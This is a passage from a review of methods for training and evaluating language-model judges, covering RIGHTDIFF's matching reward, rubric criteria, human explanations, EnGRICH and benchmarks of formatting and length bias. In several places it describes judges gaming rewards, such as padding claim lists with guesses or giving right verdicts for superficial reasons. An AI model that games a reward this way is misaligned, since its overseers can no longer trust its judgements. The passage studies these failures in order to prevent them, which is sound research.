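The instructions call for at least two firm rules, so a pair with a single bug may get two versions of the same rule, as happened here. This does little harm because the fourth step requires weighing the rules by importance instead of counting wins.

Chen and colleagues discarded examples with a wrong verdict or a false quotation, then trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges on 50,000 of the remaining examples. Each trained judge writes all four parts in one pass, with both answers in its input.

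### The matching reward

Reinforcement learning follows, on 5,000 pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. For each pair, the material differences and rules from the training example form a reference list of K items. The judge's own differences and rules form a list of M claims. The reward counts only the first L claims, where L is the smaller of M and K:

alignment = (sum of the match scores for the first L claims) / K

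reward = alignment if the verdict is correct; otherwise 0

Another language model scores each match from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each claim can match only one reference item, and a claim that is vague or wrong about the answers scores 0.

The reference for the list function has three items: the failure at n = 0 and the two rules. A judgement that states all three and chooses the bare function earns 1. If it states the failure fully and half of one rule, it earns (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. A judgement that chooses the bare function because the function is "more robust" earns nothing. So does one that makes three remarks about naming before mentioning n = 0, because the limit cuts off the fourth claim. The limit also stops judgements from adding guesses at the end of a list, which is a loophole in the reward for Rationale Consistency.

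Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on the 8-billion-parameter judge. Spurious correctness again means right verdicts for the wrong reasons.

| Training | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Verdict-only reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Verdict and alignment added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
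| No limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Verdict-only training nearly doubled spurious correctness. It also raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the better style. This would be expected of a judge that had learned to rely on appearances. The full method cut spurious correctness to 5.1% and raised accuracy on both benchmarks. When the limit was removed, the judge's lists grew to eight differences per pair, as predicted.

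The fall to 5.1% is partly a result of the training itself, which rewards the judge for matching this kind of reference. A language model wrote the reference evidence, and the filters checked only its verdicts and quotations, although Chen and colleagues describe it as human-verified. They also tested the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs whose annotators agreed, using the annotators' reasons after another model had rewritten them as differences and rules. The judge recovered 68.3% of these reasons before reinforcement learning, 54.1% after verdict-only training and 79.6% after the full method. Spurious correctness was 10.8%, 22.5% and 4.6% respectively. The main result is more convincing because the same pattern appeared with reasons that originally came from people.

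### How accurate RIGHTDIFF is in mathematics and code

Chen and colleagues claim that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models. Its average over RewardBench and RM-Bench is the highest in their comparison, but the lead doesn't come from mathematics or code. These are some of their RM-Bench results:

| Model | Total (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | 76.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 |
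| JudgeLRM, 8B | 74.4 | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from a reasoning model | 72.4 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| RubricARROW, 8B | 69.2 | 71.0 | 66.6 |

RIGHTDIFF is more than ten points behind JudgeLRM in mathematics and slightly behind three of these models in code. On RewardBench's reasoning section, nine of the 14 other models scored higher than its 86.2%. It makes up for this in conversation, where it scored 73.1% on RM-Bench and JudgeLRM scored 54.2%.

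The four stages may explain the weakness in mathematics, because none of them requires the judge to solve the problem. The instructions for the third step even tell the model not to work out the answer itself, whereas RM-R1 solves the problem first. Judging without solving is fine for the divisibility pair, where one solution visibly skips the subtraction. But suppose both solutions subtract the overlap, and one counts 33 multiples of 3 while the other counts 32. The judge can list the difference and write a rule that the counts must be correct, but it still has to find out which count is right.

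The comparison also leaves out stronger models. *RIGHTDIFF* cites *CDRRM* but omits its RM-Bench results, which are 86.1% with an unchanged 8-billion-parameter judge and 87.6% with a trained 14-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues list two more 8-billion-parameter models, BR-RM at 85.0% and R3 at 81.4%, with higher totals than RIGHTDIFF's 76.1%. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, and the 8-billion-parameter OpenRubrics judge has a total of 62.2% in *CDRRM* but 70.0% in *RIGHTDIFF*. CDRRM's ten-point lead is larger than that 7.8-point difference, so RIGHTDIFF's claim to surpass all open models doesn't hold.

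RIGHTDIFF's preferences were a useful training signal for conversation. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on them raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, from 51.3% to 56.4%. With a Skywork scalar model instead, the win rate was 55.1%. Chen and colleagues did not run a similar test for mathematics or code.

### When a criterion disguises a shallow preference

Critics of rubrics object that a model can turn a superficial difference between two answers into a reasonable-sounding rule. In one example in *CDRRM*, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a website. The worse answer stops in the middle of a sentence, and the rubric rightly forbids that. But a second hard rule forbids headers and bullet points, which the prompt never mentions. The model appears to have added this rule because the rejected answer had headers.

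Checking a rubric against the label can't catch this. In the divisibility pair, the criterion "avoids unnecessary elaboration" favours the terse answer, 47, so it would pass the filters of both OpenRubrics and CDRRM. On another prompt, the same criterion could favour a terse wrong answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRubrics may inherit biases from its models and data.

Such criteria do the most damage when a judge counts how many an answer meets. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example with one criterion for correctness and two for style, where a wrong answer in the preferred style outscores the plain correct answer, "Canberra". Similarly, a rubric with one point each for a correct count, numbered steps and a result in bold would give the wrong answer, 53, two points and the correct answer, 47, only one. Scoring by rubric can also lose information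 that a direct comparison keeps. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess legal work written by language models at three intended levels of quality. The intended order had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the lawyers' direct comparisons, but only 0.15 with their rubric scores. Legal work has no answer key, so the gap may well be smaller in mathematics and code.

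RIGHTDIFF answers the objection by hiding the responses while the model writes the rules. This should block some bad criteria. For example, a rule against headers would need both a material difference about headers and a supporting passage in the prompt, and the request for a summary contains no such passage.

But the answers are only partly hidden from the rubric writer. The list of differences includes quotations of up to 20 words from each answer, and for the list function a quotation can contain all the code that matters. The model also sees both answers when it decides which differences are material, so a preference for tidy layout can affect that decision before any rules are written. In use, the trained judge sees the full answers while it writes the rubric. It may have learned from its examples to write impartial rules, but this is untested. Chen and colleagues report ablations that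 support the matching reward, but no comparison with a judge trained on rubrics whose writer could see the answers.

Yang and colleagues propose testing each criterion by having a model write the best answer it can that breaks the criterion but meets the rest of the rubric, then edit that answer just enough to meet the criterion. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. A second test starts with an answer that meets the criterion and edits it to break the criterion. A criterion has to pass both tests. For the divisibility problem, "uses numbered steps" should fail, because a clear paragraph that reaches 47 is just as good without numbers. "Subtracts the overlap" should also fail, because a solution can reach 47 without subtracting anything. Seven of every 15 consecutive integers are divisible by 3 or 5, which gives 42 up to 90 and five more up to 100. "Counts each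 qualifying integer exactly once" should pass.

Reading the criteria is a poor substitute for such tests. When Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from RubricBench, one language model identified the better rubric 72% of the time from the text and 84% of the time from answers written to fit each version. For a second model, the figures were 36% and 77%. But the test still relies on a language model to compare the answers, and if that model is biased toward numbered steps, a criterion that requires them will pass.

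## Whether explanations make judgements more accurate

Supporters of checked reasons and of rubrics both assume that a judge can learn something from an explanation that it can't learn from a label. To test this, researchers have to keep the pairs and labels the same and change only whether the judge gets the explanations. Few experiments come close to this. Their results also depend on whether the explanation is put in the prompt, used as text to imitate, or used to set the standard for a reward.

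### Explanations in the prompt

A worked example gives a judge several kinds of help at once. If a developer puts the list-function pair and its explanation into the prompt, the example shows the judge the format of a verdict, a good program next to a bad one, and the reason the bad one is wrong, which is that it fails at n = 0. Any rise in accuracy could come from the format, the contrast or the explanation.

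In *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the effect of explanations. They gave language models a few solved examples from each of 40 difficult tasks, with an explanation after each answer. They compared these explanations with control texts, such as the same words in random order or the explanation of a different example. The real explanations helped more than the controls, which suggests that the models used the content and didn't just benefit from a longer prompt. Only large models benefited. The models answered questions rather than judging pairs of answers, and they were much weaker than current ones.

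In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) separated the effect of seeing contrasting answers from the effect of analysing them. They showed a model a good and a bad answer, asked it to summarise the difference, then had it write a new answer like the good one. Most of their tasks concerned style, such as whether an answer should be funny or serious. In the one task with a checkable result, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and the bad examples were its own failed attempts. The table shows how often it succeeded in 500 trials.

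| Contents of the prompt | GPT-3 (%) | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 |
| Two good examples | 77.2 | 81.0 | 90.0 |
| One good and one bad example | 80.1 | 86.6 | 92.3 |
| The model's analysis of the good and bad examples, without the examples | 79.0 | 84.0 | 90.3 |
| One good and one bad example, with the analysis | 83.0 | 87.2 | 94.3 |

Replacing a good example with a bad one raised success by two to six points. Adding the analysis raised it by a further 0.6 to 2.9 points, or three to 15 sentences. The model wrote the analysis itself, so it could only spell out what it had already noticed. A reference explanation might help more, since it can include an error the model would have missed.

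Recent tests of judges leave out explanations. Jayarao and colleagues gave small Qwen3 judges example pairs with only verdicts. On mathematics and code, the 4-billion-parameter judge gained 3.6 points from three examples but only 2.1 from seven. A judge less than half that size stayed between 65% and 66% throughout. Examples helped more on safety questions, where seven of them raised the larger judge's score from 84.2% to 91.7%. This makes sense if examples mainly show a judge what the developer wants, such as when to prefer a refusal, and don't improve its ability to do calculations such as counting multiples of 15.

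*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) reports similar tests with eight labelled examples. Of two 7-billion-parameter judges, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 70.6% to 73.0% on mathematics and code, while LLaVA-OneVision fell from 52.8% to 49.7%. LLaVA-OneVision also fell from 82.9% to 43.4% on ordinary chat, so the long prompt itself may have caused the decline. The paper's proposed method avoids long prompts. It averages a model's internal activations over up to 130 labelled examples and inserts the averages into selected parts of the model when it judges a new answer. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL reached 78.9% on mathematics and code and LLaVA-OneVision reached 69.0%, again without explanations.

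No recent study appears to isolate the effect of explanations in the prompt of a judge of mathematics or code. Such a study would take little compute, because it needs no training. Researchers could give a judge the same labelled pairs in three versions: without explanations, with the right explanations, and with explanations swapped between pairs, so that the list-function pair came with the remark about double counting. If the judge is more accurate with the right explanations than with the swapped ones, their content matters. A fourth version could replace the explanations with extra labelled pairs of the same total length, to show whether explanations or more examples are the better use of limited space.

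### Explanations as text to imitate

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared learning from human explanations with learning from labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their dataset, a forerunner of HelpSteer3, has about 7,100 pairs of answers to general requests. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, and each justified the choice in free text averaging about 100 words. The researchers trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this data. Some learned to write a justification followed by a verdict, one learned to write only the verdict, and others became scalar models.

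| Training | RewardBench, overall (%) | RewardBench, mathematics and code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| One justification per pair, then the verdict | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Up to three justifications per pair, then the verdict | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Scalar model, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Scalar model, loss multiplied by the strength of the preference | 92.7 | 96.0 |

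The best model, a scalar one also trained on helpfulness ratings, scored 94.1% overall. Training the judge to write justifications improved its overall score, but training it on verdicts alone improved it more. In mathematics and code, the judge trained on up to three justifications per pair scored slightly below the untrained model, six points below the verdict-only version and 13 points below the ordinary scalar model. Extra justifications lowered accuracy in mathematics and code but raised it from 71.7% to 82.2% on difficult chat pairs.

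Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's reasons. They also caution that the dataset is small, covers general topics and gave annotators little guidance on how to write. The training method may also be partly responsible. Imitation weights every token equally, but only a few tokens in a 100-word justification determine which answer wins. Most of the training therefore goes into reproducing the annotators' wording, whereas verdict-only training goes entirely into choosing the better answer.

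Li and colleagues trained two judges to imitate 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3, with mixed results. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% to 61.4%, while that of Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1% to 65.2%. Qwen's largest losses were on RewardBench 2, from 52.3% to 46.2%, and RM-Bench, from 69.9% to 65.1%, both of which include mathematics. HelpSteer3's instructions called for only 10 to 50 words per justification, so Qwen may have learned to write less analysis than it needed.

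Imitation has worked better with a very large number of explanations written by a model. For Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, the human feedback in HelpSteer3 was only a starting point. They used it to train a helper model that reads a pair with its label and writes a reason for the label. The helper writes several candidate reasons, and the developers keep the one with the highest score:

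score = −log P(reason given the pair and label) / log P(reason alone)

Both logarithms are negative, so the score is negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Suppose the sentence about the six shared multiples has a log-probability of −40 with the divisibility pair in the helper's input and −100 without it, which gives a score of −0.4. A stock phrase such as "the first answer is more accurate" might have log-probabilities of −8 and −10, which give −0.8, so the developers would keep the sentence about the shared multiples. The formula favours reasons that are specific to the pair, though these can still be false.

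The judge, GRAM-R², learned to imitate the helper's reasons for a million labelled pairs. Each of three further rounds added 500,000 unlabelled examples, with verdicts from the judge and reasons from the helper. Finally, the judge trained on the human explanations in HelpSteer3. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 89.8% on the mathematics pairs of RM-Bench. A standard generative model trained on the same labelled pairs scored 81.1%, and a scalar model scored 78.3%. With 3 billion parameters, the three models scored 88.8%, 72.1% and 70.6% respectively.

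The gains in mathematics are large, but it isn't clear how much of them came from the explanations. GRAM-R² also used the unlabelled examples and the final round of training, and its helper was a larger and newer model than the judge. The explanations may have worked mainly by teaching the judge to analyse both answers before choosing.

### Explanations as a standard for rewards: EnGRICH

In EnGRICH, a method by Li and colleagues, a helper model called MetaCritic learns from a small number of human critiques and then produces standards for the other pairs.

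MetaCritic has two parts. One reads a pair and writes one to five key points that a good critique should cover. The other checks the judge's critique and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the two list functions, suppose the key points are that the documented function returns the whole list at n = 0 and that the bare function works for every allowed n. A critique that mentions only the failure at n = 0 has one match and one missing point, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it also claims that the bare function fails at n = 1, the missing point becomes an incorrect one and the score drops to 2/4, or 0.5. A mistake therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. But the formula counts only the listed points, so reporting a nonexistent bug that none of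 them covers doesn't lower the score.

The reward works as in RM-NLHF, except that a correct verdict receives 1 plus half of its Keypoint-F1. The two critiques above would receive 1.33 and 1.25, and a judgement that picks the bare function because it is "more robust" would receive 1.

The key points also guide the revision of one failed judgement when all eight sampled judgements of a pair are wrong and earn 0. Suppose the revision reaches the right verdict and scores 0.67. It earns 1.33 and replaces the failed judgement, which raises the group average to 0.17. EnGRICH subtracts this average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of about +1.17 and each of the seven wrong judgements has an advantage of −0.17. The developers remove the key points from the prompt for the update because the judge has to learn to write such a judgement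 without them.

A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns the human critiques into key points for MetaCritic to imitate. MetaCritic then keeps learning to write key points while the judge trains. It gets a higher reward when its key points rank the judge's critiques correctly, with those that have correct verdicts first. On pairs with a human critique, MetaCritic must also rank critiques with equally good verdicts by how well they match the human's points.

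On the remaining pairs, only the verdicts determine the right order, so a shallow key point can earn a reward. MetaCritic's earlier training on human critiques makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Shallow criteria can pass the filters of OpenRubrics and CDRRM in much the same way.

### The comparison on 60,000 pairs

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other training methods on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

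| Training | Pairs available | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO on the judge's own right and wrong judgements | 60,000 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Verdict-only reward | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale Consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

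EnGRICH beat the verdict-only reward by 3.3 points on Qwen and 2.9 on Gemma, and scored higher on all seven benchmarks with both models. Its largest gains were in following instructions and judging writing. On the instruction-following benchmark, Qwen scored 62.6% with EnGRICH and 56.2% with the verdict-only reward.

The two earlier methods that reward good reasons did no better than verdict-only training. RM-NLHF was 0.3 points ahead on Qwen and 0.2 behind on Gemma, compared with a gain of about two points in its original paper. Rationale Consistency needs a human explanation for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 pairs, a fifth of the data. It still matched the verdict-only reward on Qwen. The 12,000 explanations may have helped as much as the 48,000 extra labels, or the extra labels may have added little. The comparison doesn't include a verdict-only run on the same 12,000 pairs,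 which would show which explanation is right.

Experiments with parts of EnGRICH removed show where its advantage comes from. Gemma averaged 70.3% with the full method, 69.3% without guided revision, and about 68.2% without the keypoint reward. When the developers used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average fell to 67.4%, the same as with the verdict-only reward. When MetaCritic wrote key points for all pairs but stopped learning after its initial training, the average was 66.7%, slightly worse than when explanations were ignored.

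Human explanations therefore added almost nothing to accuracy when each affected only the pair it explained. They helped once a model had learned from them what to look for in other pairs and had continued to adjust to those pairs' labels. This fits the main argument for rubrics, that a lesson is more valuable when it applies to more than one pair.

Li and colleagues also compared training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques, while keeping all 60,000 pairs and labels. With more critiques, the judge became more accurate, and both its reasons and the key points improved. Even a small number of critiques helped. This is the most direct evidence that explanations help beyond labels alone. However, Qwen3.7-Max processed every critique before MetaCritic learned from it, so more critiques also meant more help from a much stronger model. A fair test would have Qwen3.7-Max write key points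 for the same pairs without seeing the human critiques. If those key points worked equally well, developers could do without the human critiques.

Another test covers mathematics and code directly. Each judge picked two of eight answers to a question and wrote a critique of them, and another model used the critique to produce a final answer. On a set that included MATH-500 and HumanEval+, EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than the other trained judges' critiques did. Since each judge chose its own two answers, some of the improvement may come from better choices rather than better critiques.

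### People who have to give reasons

Explanations might also make the labels more accurate. An annotator who has to say what is wrong with the answer 53 must look for the error, and may notice that the tidy solution counts six numbers twice. But an annotator can choose on a first impression and find a reason afterwards.

Research outside mathematics and code suggests that explaining a judgement can make it more or less accurate. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had to support their judgements with an excerpt from the page were more reliable, and with some practice they took hardly any longer. In *Thinking Too Much*, by Wilson and Schooler (1991), students who analysed their reasons before rating strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just gave a rating.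 Finding the bug in a program is more like finding a relevant passage than like tasting jam, so giving reasons probably helps annotators judge correctness. It may help less when they compare two layouts.

The HelpSteer datasets can't show whether explanations make judgements more accurate, because all their annotators had to give reasons and there is no comparison group without them. Requiring reasons was not enough to produce consistent labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was only 0.49 before filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by discarding outlying scores and then dropping the pairs on which annotators still disagreed or had no clear overall preference.

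Another way to help annotators is to give them a model-written critique. OpenAI tested this for code with CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The original program, the altered one and the description form an explained pair. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques using reinforcement learning from human feedback, on data that included these altered programs.

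CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real bugs.

CriticGPT's success is evidence that critiques help people find errors, which isn't quite the same as helping them choose the better of two programs. If both programs are correct, a critique that reports a nonexistent error in one of them could lead an annotator to the wrong label. The later annotation experiment for Skywork-Reward-V2 measured how outside help affects labels, but its results don't separate out the effect of critiques.

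### How much of the evidence concerns mathematics and code

EnGRICH provides the best evidence that explanations improve accuracy, but little of it is about mathematics or code. Of its 12,000 human critiques, 2,717 concern code and 1,536 science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The pairs without critiques include 8,000 in mathematics and 6,000 in code. Mathematics and code account for half of the RM-Bench score, a fifth of the RewardBench 2 score and a little over a fifth of the HelpSteer3 test. Together, these shares make up about 13% of the seven-benchmark average, and a benchmark of mixed skills adds a little more. On RM-Bench, where mathematics and code have the largest share, EnGRICH beat the verdict-only reward by 1.3 points on Qwen and 2.1 on Gemma, less than its average lead.

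The original experiment on Rationale Consistency is still the best source of separate figures for code and mathematics. Rewarding models for their reasons raised RM-Bench accuracy on code by three to four points, but in mathematics it helped only the smaller model. A developer who uses explanations as a standard for rewards can therefore hope to gain a few points in code, and perhaps less in mathematics if the judge is already strong.

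The case for imitating human explanations is much weaker. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a judge trained to imitate them scored six points lower in mathematics and code than one trained only on verdicts. Imitating a model's explanations may work better, but GRAM-R² changed too many things at once to show how much better.

Even the gains from rewarding reasons are small compared with the 19 points that Qwen3-4B gained in mathematics and code by reasoning before its verdict. Li and colleagues trained the same model with that reasoning switched off, so, as with CDRRM, the judge might have done some of the analysis unaided if it had been left on.

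## Whether judges reward presentation over correctness

A judge can write out its reasoning and still prefer the wrong answer, 53, because of its headings and numbered steps. This complaint combines two claims. The first is that presentation sways a judge, meaning that it decides the verdict between answers with the same content, such as a plain and a formatted copy of one correct solution. The second is that presentation outweighs an error, so that a well-formatted 53 beats a plain 47. In the two-weight model, where a is the weight on correctness and b is the weight on formatting, the first claim requires only that b isn't zero, while the second requires b to be larger than a. Many experiments show that presentation sways judges, but fewer show that it outweighs errors.

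### RM-Bench: every style against every other

A fair test has to vary correctness and presentation independently. If the correct answers always look better, or always look worse, a judge that consistently favors or penalizes formatting can get a perfect score without checking correctness.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a grid of correct and incorrect answers, each in three styles. The benchmark has 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, along with questions on chat and safety. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers used an answer key or a set of tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o's answers are usually long and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers kept these as the formatted versions, had GPT-4o strip the markup to make detailed plain versions, and had it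 summarise those to make short ones. In mathematics, the three versions average about 720, 500 and 320 tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Comparing each correct version with each incorrect version then gives nine comparisons per problem. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to 47, the correct answer to the divisibility problem, for being correct. It also gives any answer 0 points if it is short, 1.5 if it is detailed and 3 if it is formatted. The table shows the score for 47 minus the score for 53.

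| | 53, short | 53, detailed | 53, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, short | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 47, detailed | +3.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 47, formatted | +5.0 | +3.5 | +2.0 |

Easy accuracy is the average accuracy below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average on the diagonal, where the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average above it, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. This reward model would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 67% on hard ones, because a formatted 53 beats a short 47. A model that scored answers only on style would get 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

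A judge can have high hard accuracy without judging carefully. Of the 20 best models in the original results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy, 69.4%, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5%. It seems to have preferred plainer answers, which raised its hard accuracy and lowered its easy accuracy. A judge without such a preference would score about the same on both. The short versions of the answers leave out some of the working, so a judge that prefers the longer ones may be responding to the extra working as well as the style.

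### Scores in mathematics and code

The best model overall in 2024 was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model. Across all subjects, it was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A model that merely failed to detect errors would have scored about 50%, so the more elaborate style must have led it to prefer the wrong answers.

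These figures are now out of date. The best of the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models did far better in the hard setting. In 2026, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that Wang and colleagues trained to match human reasons averaged 95.5% in mathematics and 84.4% in code across all three settings. Even if all its mistakes were in the hard setting, its accuracy there would be at least 86% in mathematics, but only about 53% in code. Elaborate wrong answers therefore no longer mislead the best judges very often in mathematics, but a sizeable bias towards them is still possible in code.

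Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench predicts the results of training. They took reward models trained on four preference datasets and measured how well the matching policies did in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation with RM-Bench scores was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

### JudgeBench: errors in matching styles

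*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the styles of the two answers similar. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Since the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on one model's characteristic style. The labels come from automatic checks against answer keys and tests. GPT-4o mini also checked each answer, and the researchers dropped answers on which the two checks disagreed. Most of the dropped answers were correct but had failed the automatic check because of their format.

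The benchmark has 350 pairs, and judges see each one in both orders. If they choose a different answer when the order changes, the pair counts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right on about 25% of pairs. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of the original results. The judges had to write their own answer before comparing the two in the pair.

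| Model | Type | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | judge | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | judge | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | judge | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 76.8 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 83.9 | 50.0 |

The two models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, had the largest lead in code. More recent judges, such as those of Wang and colleagues, can do better.

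GPT-4o was worse at judging code than at writing it. It solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. In mathematics it solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. Judging each pair in both orders makes the task harder, but this applies equally to both subjects, so it can't explain the difference between them. Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in mathematics are generally easier to identify than errors in code.

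Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in both benchmarks, and its scores suggest different problems in the two subjects. In mathematics it usually chose the correct answer when the styles were similar (76.8%), but not when the wrong answer was more elaborate (28.4%). Presentation therefore seems to have outweighed errors that the model could detect. In code it did no better than chance when the styles were similar, so it may have relied on presentation because it couldn't tell which answer was correct. The comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks use different problems. If it holds, the model needs to give presentation less weight in mathematics and get better at reading code.

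### When the content is the same

The most direct evidence that presentation sways judges comes from pairs with the same content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models 50 pairs in which one answer used Markdown and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The bias score is

bias = P(judge prefers the formatted answer) − P(judge prefers the plain answer)

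A judge that picked the formatted answer 80% of the time and the plain one 4% of the time, and called the rest ties, would score +0.76. In a separate set of pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, and a positive score means the judge picked the longer one more often.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
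| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether the formatted answers really were easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o 53%. With only 60 human judgements, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 70%, but even 70% is below the rates of those four judges.

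None of these pairs compares a well-formatted wrong answer with a plainer correct one, so a judge with a bias of +0.76 might still reject every wrong answer. The same judges did respond to missing content. In 25 further pairs where one answer was cut short, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges on questions from GSM8K, MATH and a collection of school science questions. Each question has two answers that are meant to be correct, and accuracy measures how often a judge chooses the clearer, more coherent one. They then tested the judges on versions in which one answer contained padding or had an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry. The table gives each judge's average accuracy on the original and altered pairs.

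| Judge | Original (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 81 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 99 | 87 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 81 |

The judges from 2026 lost at least as much accuracy as GPT-4o, but not always for the same reasons as older judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges penalised it. The newer judges had also almost stopped favouring an answer for its position. Lukassen and colleagues could detect the bias against padding because they padded the better answers as well as the worse ones. An earlier benchmark padded only the worse answers, so the same bias would have looked like good judgement there.

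Part of the drop may be justified rather than a sign of bias, because an angry or padded explanation can be less clear than the original. Some of the emotional rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some had made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and that only human judgements of the same pairs could show whether they did.

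They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. In another test, they broke the reasoning in the better answer so that the other answer became better. The probability that a typical model gave the damaged answer fell by 0.83, so these models do respond to broken arguments. Grading an informal proof also requires noticing broken arguments, but a gap in a real proof may be much subtler than a flaw that a model inserted on purpose.

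### When an error is at stake

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length can change a reward model's choice between a right and a wrong answer in mathematics. They took GSM8K questions, each with a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), and had a model write a longer version of the correct one (477 words). The wrong answer stays the same, so a reward model that detects its error should score both correct versions above it.

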